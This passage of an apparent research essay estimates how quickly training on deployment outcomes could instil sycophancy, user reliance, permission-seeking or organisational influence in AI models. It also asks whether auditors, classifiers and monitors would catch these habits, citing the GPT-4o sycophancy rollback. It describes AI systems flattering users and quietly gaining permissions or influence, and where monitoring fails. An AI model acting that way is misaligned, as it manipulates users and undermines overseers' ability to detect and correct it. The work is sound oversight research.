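A larger effect is more plausible for social chatbots, which people use partly for company. One version that Nie and colleagues describe raised engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, by 8.8%. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people chose which AI to keep talking to. Those who chose the affirming one tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People might well come back to feel understood, though a choice made after three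 short conversations is weak evidence of what they would do the following week.

A company that trains on predictions of whether users will return might lose the effect altogether. Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to model than reactions. Predictions can also fail in live use, as with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot. A reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, well above the usual 50–65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The developers concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores.

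### Wider permissions and later success

In case C, an agent obtains wider permissions in one task in a thousand, which makes the user's next task one percentage point more likely to succeed. Nobody has published an estimate of either number. The update to Cursor's Composer that Jackson and colleagues tested made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. If the success rate starts at 80%, one point is a relative gain of 1.25%, so a single permission would help the task it affects more than half as much as that update helped on average. An effect that large is believable if the agent would otherwise have stopped to wait for approval, but probably too high if the user can approve in a second.

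The t-statistic would rise from 2.5 to 7.9 if the action share were 1%, and fall to 0.8 if it were 0.01%. How the company assigns credit can matter much more than the action share.

Advertisers face the same problem when a customer sees several ads before buying something. Lewis and colleagues describe one rule that gives the first and last ads 40% of the credit each and divides the remaining 20% among the ads in between. Another gives all the credit to the last ad the customer clicked.

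Suppose a company divides the reward for a successful task among the steps that led to it, and adds each share to the reward for the task in which the step occurred. If the request for permission was the first step, it gets 40% of the credit and the t-statistic is about 0.9. If it was one of ten middle steps, it gets 2% and t is 0.05, and raising t to 2.8 takes about 31 billion tasks. Under the last-click rule, it gets no credit. The t-statistic falls because the credited benefit shrinks while the earlier task's own noise stays the same size.

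Crediting a request with the results of later tasks can also make the effect easier to learn. If the company based the request's reward on the next ten tasks, and the permission made each task one percentage point more likely to succeed, the t-statistic would be 7.9 if the results were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, it would still be 3.4.

If only a tenth of the benefit is credited, the t-statistic is 0.25, and raising it to 2.8 takes about 125 times the original 10 million tasks. The credited benefit is then so small that it disappears if one user in a thousand is annoyed enough by the request to reject work they would otherwise have accepted.

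### Influence over whole organisations

In Case D, an agent influences what an organisation buys or whom it consults, and the only record of success is whether the organisation renews its contract. If 80% renew, an effect of 0.01 standard deviations is 0.4 percentage points. A comparison of 10,000 organisations would almost certainly not detect it.

Taking the action more often would not raise t, which is already highest when the split is even. An even split is also optimistic, because a single model treats nearly all large customers alike. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would create lasting differences between those organisations. But a model trained on one organisation's data would have thousands of edits to learn from but only one contract.

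The t-statistic depends heavily on the number of organisations, and would be 7.9 if all 2.5 million businesses that use OpenAI's products had comparable outcomes. But many of them are probably small firms with little for an agent to influence, and the AI company sees its own contract with a customer but seldom the customer's other decisions.

The size of the effect is even more uncertain, and the assumed value may be too low. With 10,000 organisations, the t-statistic reaches 2.8 if influence raises the renewal rate by 2.2 percentage points. An agent that drafts the comparison of competing suppliers, including its own, could plausibly have an effect that large.

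Developers can also create organisational outcomes in simulation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes organisations of AI agents that learn from collective rewards. The last seven training steps included 101,000 rollouts, or simulated runs, ten times the number of organisations in case D. With the same effect as in case D and an even split, those seven steps would give a t-statistic of 1.6, and about 22 steps would give 2.8.

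Conventions did spread among the simulated agents. Thumbs-up reactions on their message board rose from about 0.5 to 8 per rollout, and the agents used them mostly to acknowledge messages. The count does not show whether acknowledging messages raised the reward. It is also unclear whether influence that works on simulated colleagues would work on a real purchasing department.

### How long the data would take to collect

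The next table replaces assumptions with published figures where they exist and gives the time needed to reach a t-statistic of 2.8. For ChatGPT, it uses Cider Chat's rating rate and conversation length.

| Case | Published inputs | Assumed inputs | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Share of flattering conversations, daily messages, messages per conversation, share with a rating | Effect | 330,000 rated conversations | Under an hour |
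| B | Weekly users, share of conversations with signs of reliance | Effect, share of users whose outcomes enter training (a tenth) | 480 million user-weeks | 4 weeks, plus a week's wait |
| C | Weekly users of OpenAI's agents (35 million) | Effect, action share, ten tasks per user a week, share of linked tasks (a tenth) | 13 million tasks | 2.5 days |
| C, with a tenth of the benefit credited | As above | As above | 1.26 billion tasks | 36 weeks |
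| D | None | All | 314,000 yearly contracts | 31 years |

The data can come from several versions of the model, as long as nothing changes the effect or the habit before enough updates accumulate.

In case A, the model would learn from the ratings first, and any correction would come later. After adding training examples in which users push back, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, so the examples may not account for the whole drop. Halving the action share reduces the t-statistic by only 29%, and the model would then need about two hours of ratings instead of one.

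In case B, a model that changes every five hours would go through 34 versions before the first users have had a week to return. Meta released eight chatbot versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. At that pace, a single version could be in use just about long enough to collect the required data.

If the company credits only a tenth of the benefit in case C, the model will probably change before enough data accumulates, which would take 36 weeks. In that time, Meta would release about seven versions, and Composer could change about 1,200 times. By then, an agent might have learned to work in a sandbox where wider permissions make no difference. A smaller company would take far longer. If it trained on batches of 100,000 linked tasks every five hours, it would need about 126 training cycles, or 26 days, with full credit, and about 12,600 cycles, or seven years,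 with a tenth of the credit.

Case D would need 31 years of data, and few of today's contracts, products or AI companies are likely to last that long in their present form. Even that figure assumes that each year's renewals are independent of the last. If the same organisations received the same treatment every year, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 from year to year, the t-statistic would never rise above about 0.7.

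### Growing volumes and generous assumptions

People who expect training to find these effects can point to fast-growing volumes. Business users' requests to OpenAI's most capable models grew 3.5-fold in seven months of 2026. If linked agent tasks grew at that rate, case C would take 22 weeks instead of 36.

Linking actions to outcomes more accurately would help more than increasing volume. Suppose agents take on longer tasks, so the company sees a tenth as many, but it can credit each permission with its whole benefit instead of a tenth of it. The t-statistic then rises from 0.25 to 0.79, even with a tenth of the data.

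Companies can also infer outcomes that users never state. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* therefore estimates satisfaction from the wording of developers' prompts. If such a method labeled every conversation instead of the 2% with ratings, a company would have 50 times as many outcomes. Even if 30% of the labels were wrong, the t-statistic would be 2.8 times as large.

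Small effects can also add up. *Family learning* (2017), a paper on A/B testing, calculates that 200 changes that each raise engagement by 0.2% would together raise it by about 50%. The same arithmetic could apply to 200 minor habits that each gain a little influence. But if each had a t of only 0.25, training would strengthen about 120 of them and weaken about 80, losing much of the combined gain.

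Sceptics can reply that the assumed effects are far too large. Athey and colleagues observe that effects in online experiments are often extremely small compared with the standard deviation of the outcome. Large effects on a company's main measures are rare in mature products, according to *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, because earlier changes have already captured the easy gains. Those experiments also test ideas that somebody expected to work, unlike a model's accidental habits.

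If every effect were a tenth as large, each case would need a hundred times as much data. With the published action share, case A would need about 33 million ratings, which ChatGPT could still collect in four days. Case B in its original form would need 12.7 billion user-weeks, or about two years of outcomes from a tenth of OpenAI's users. Case C with partial credit would need nearly 70 years of linked tasks, and case D would need 31 million organisations. The sceptics' reply is therefore weak when applied to flattery but strong when applied to slow influence that a company can only partly trace.

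Growth in data could in principle make such small effects detectable. At 3.5-fold every seven months, data increases a hundredfold in a little over two years. The number of agent tasks might keep growing at that rate for a while, since one person can run many agents, but the number of users can't grow a hundredfold because OpenAI already has 1.2 billion.

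## Whether overseers could find the effect in the same data

A company that has recorded enough outcomes to train a habit into its model also has the records to study that habit. This suggests, reassuringly, that an auditor can detect whatever training can learn from deployment data. The auditor might be a team inside the company or an outside body with access to its logs.

The claim is false if taken literally, because training often moves a habit in the rewarded direction on too little data for a significance test to detect the effect. But an auditor doesn't have to use the same comparison as training.

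### Experiments and counts

An auditor can detect the effect with far less data than training needs by running a randomised experiment. The agent that occasionally obtains wider permissions makes the user's next task one percentage point more likely to succeed when it has them. If training credits only a tenth of this benefit, it needs about 1.26 billion linked tasks to learn the effect reliably. An auditor could switch the permissions on for a random half of consenting users' tasks and measure the whole benefit. This takes about 50,000 tasks and also removes confounding.

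An auditor can also wait for slow outcomes. A company that trains on results from 90 days ago has to correct for every change in the model since then, but an auditor who only wants to know what the old version did doesn't. Pooling months of data is less of an advantage, because training also accumulates evidence over months, one update at a time. Effects on contract renewals are as hard to detect in an audit as in training, because the number of organisations limits both.

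The auditor's biggest advantage is being able to ignore the payoff and count how often the behaviour occurs. If its share rises from p₁ to p₂ between two versions of the model, detecting the rise with 80% power takes this many conversations from each version:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, *n* is about 23,500, or 47,000 for both versions. If the behaviour raises the outcome by 0.01 standard deviations, detecting that effect at a share of 1 in 1,000 takes a sample of 79 million. Counting the behaviour takes a much smaller sample because it doesn't use users' outcomes, so differences in task difficulty and changes in users add no noise. The effect on the outcome would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be detectable with the same total sample as the doubling.

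The auditor would usually have time to do this. With the step size and half-point effect used earlier, the policy gradient would take about 500 million episodes to double a habit that starts at 1 in 1,000, so checking one episode in 10,000 would be enough.

An auditor who compares only neighbouring versions could miss a drift that is obvious against a fixed earlier version. Suppose each update makes the habit 1% more common. Detecting the change from one version to the next would take 158 million conversations per version. After 70 updates, about two weeks at Cursor's pace, the habit would be twice as common, and an auditor comparing the first version with the latest could detect the change with 23,500 conversations from each.

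Counts can change because the users change, which is one reason the rising trend in Claude's feedback data can't be attributed to Claude. Running the old and new versions on the same prompts removes this problem for single replies, but not for behaviour that develops over weeks with one person.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider systems that adapt to each user separately, through stored notes or changes to their weights. Testing such a system after every adaptation would be ideal, but they call this infeasible when adaptation is frequent and differs between users. At five conversations a week, one user would take 90 years to produce 23,500 conversations. An auditor can pool users, but the average may hide the few copies that have changed most. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running systems through long simulated histories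 before release and building monitors that forecast how behaviour will develop. They acknowledge that forecasting may face fundamental obstacles like those in other dynamical systems.

### Knowing what to count

These sample sizes apply only if somebody has already thought to look for the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that was easy to count but took months to explain. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company investigated complaints that the model was overfamiliar and checked it for verbal tics. The check covered "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few of them and asked to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

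The increase didn't look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task that did and didn't mention the creatures. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause.

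That reward came from the developers, not from users' outcomes, but an auditor of deployment training would face a harder version of the same problem. A word search makes few mistakes, although even in this case most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Influence has no characteristic words to search for, since an assistant can gain standing permission by asking for it, by complaining about interruptions, or by doing noticeably worse work without it. Sometimes a habit that nobody has named still changes a metric the company already tracks, as when Cursor noticed a fall in edits.

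An auditor without a specific suspicion can test a long list of habits. If none of 1,000 habits has changed, a 5% significance level still produces about 50 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the t-statistic has to exceed 4.06 instead of 1.96, and 80% power takes about three times as much data. With a million tests, it takes five times as much. The increase is modest for counts, where 1,000 tests raise the requirement from 23,500 conversations per version to about 72,000.

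Skipping the correction is worse. In 2022, Kohavi and colleagues gave a formula for the *false positive risk*, the probability that a significant improvement is not real:

false positive risk = 0.025π/(0.025π + 0.8(1 − π))

Here π is the share of tested ideas that have no effect, and the tests have 80% power. If only 1% of the habits on the auditor's list have really become more common, 76% of the significant increases will be false positives. The stricter threshold for 1,000 tests reduces this to 0.3%, if there is enough data to bring the power back to 80%.

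After the correction for multiple tests, an auditor looking at payoffs may detect almost none of the habits that training strengthens. If a thousand habits each have an expected t-statistic of 0.5, training strengthens about 690 of them, but an auditor who tests each one at the corrected threshold will identify 0.2 on average.

The auditor can do far better by testing the habits as a group. If someone lists in advance a thousand ways of gaining influence and averages their effects, the expected t-statistic is 15.8. The auditor would then know that the habits have a positive effect on average, but not which ones are responsible. The test depends on a good list, because thousands of habits with no effect would dilute the average, and any unfamiliar form of influence missing from the list would go untested.

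### A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time

A company would normally use a classifier, often another language model, to count a behaviour in tens of thousands of conversations. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the conversations with the behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of those without it. The table shows its results for a million conversations with each version of the model.

| Version | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flagged |
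|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, behaviour in 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| New, behaviour in 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |

With the old version, 92% of the flags are false, so when the behaviour doubles, the number of flags rises by only 8%. Detecting that rise takes about 222,000 conversations per version, which is nine times as many as with a perfect classifier but far fewer than the 79 million needed to detect the payoff.

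This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%. If the new version writes in a slightly different style and the rate rises to 1.1%, the classifier adds about 1,000 false flags, more than the 890 flags that the doubling adds. More data can't correct this. A safety improvement that made the model's wording plainer could also lower the false-positive rate and hide a real increase.

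Such shifts are likely in a model that keeps learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated on the released version may flag situations the system has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that even small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

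Overseers can solve much of the problem by reading some of the flagged conversations. If they check 1,000 flags from each version in the example, they should confirm about 83 for the old one and 153 for the new one, a difference of nearly five standard errors. Those 2,000 flags would come from roughly 177,000 conversations. Measuring the false-positive rate instead would be much less efficient, because even with 10,000 hand-checked harmless conversations, the estimate's standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the behaviour's share in the old version.

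Error rates can also be below 1%. In *Who's in Charge?*, the classifiers found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, so they wrongly flagged at most 0.076% of all conversations for it. The filter that removed irrelevant conversations kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of any kind. Still, some errors were systematic. A classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority also flagged users who made Claude address *them* as "Master".

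The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample included 1.5 million conversations, but it doesn't account for classifier error, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Missed cases are harder to deal with than false flags because nobody reads the conversations that the classifier passes. Misses may also become more common if the company trains on the classifier's verdicts, as happened with Williams and Carroll's booking assistant. An auditor therefore needs some checks that are never used in training, including a random sample of unflagged conversations.

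### When a weak test finds something

An auditor who wants to know whether influence brings a benefit still has to test the outcome, often with too little data. Such a test usually finds no significant effect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains why a significant result can be badly wrong. An estimate is significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true effect is a tenth of a standard error, every significant estimate is at least 19 times the size of the true effect, and many have the wrong sign.

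Gelman and Carlin call a significant result with the wrong sign a *Type S error*. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The next table gives both for several expected t-statistics, along with the chance that training on the same data moves the habit in the wrong direction.

| Expected t-statistic | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio | Chance that training moves the wrong way |
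|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 39% | 23 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 9 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 | 16% |
| 2.8 | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 | 0.3% |

In the weakest test, an overseer who waits for a statistically significant result is hardly more likely to get the direction of the effect right. Training gets the direction wrong more often, but later batches can correct the error. An overseer, however, may act on a single significant result, and might forbid a harmless habit or conclude from an estimate with the wrong sign that users dislike being influenced.

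Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But known influences on the sex ratio seldom shift it by more than a percentage point or two, and the standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and be 25 times too large on average. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise researchers to take a plausible effect size from outside evidence and use it to work out what a study as large as theirs could have shown.

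A recent example comes from web experiments. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding a website's square elements raised the click-through rate by 55%. Their field test had 919 visits, with 32 clicks in 445 visits to the square version and 53 in 474 to the rounded one. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026).

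| Test | Sample | Increase in clicks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian DIY chain | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Together, the three replications give an increase of 0.21%, which is not significantly different from zero. A 2% increase would have been respectable for such a change, but the original test had only 3% power to detect one. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that at that power, a significant result in the right direction exaggerates the effect about 28 times. If the true increase is 0.21%, the exaggeration is more than 200 times.

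The original site no longer exists, so the replications used different websites and buttons and can't rule out a larger effect on the original site. But a difference in setting is a poor explanation for a gap this wide. Before the results from the two Norwegian sites were available, 87 people with A/B testing experience predicted the effect, and the highest guess was 8.2%.

These experimenters could tell that a 55% gain was implausible because they had seen thousands of similar tests, in which gains were typically below 1%. Nobody has a comparable record for influence effects. If a small audit found that encouraging reliance raised return visits by 55%, an overseer would have little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

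### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 passed its tests for a different reason. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

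Before the launch, standard evaluations generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behavior. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

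The new reward encouraged, among other things, responses that users liked. The A/B tests also measured whether users liked the model, so a model that had learned to please them would do well. Nothing in this account suggests that noise hid the effect. An auditor who measures the same outcome that training rewarded may only confirm that the training worked.

Sycophantic replies would probably have been easy to count. OpenAI hasn't published how often the old and new versions were sycophantic, but if the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 10% to 15%, about 700 conversations with each version would have been enough to detect the increase. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not made measuring it part of the launch process.

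Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to that process and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try models early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce the reward for flattery that users later regret. It would also increase the reward for slow influence, such as growing reliance, because more of the benefit would fall within the period that the company rewards.

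OpenAI later began to score reliance directly. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for handling emotional reliance rises from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version, where 1 is the best possible. According to the addendum, the evaluations are new and their error rates don't represent average traffic. An auditor would still have to count cases in real conversations to find out how often ChatGPT encourages reliance in ordinary use.
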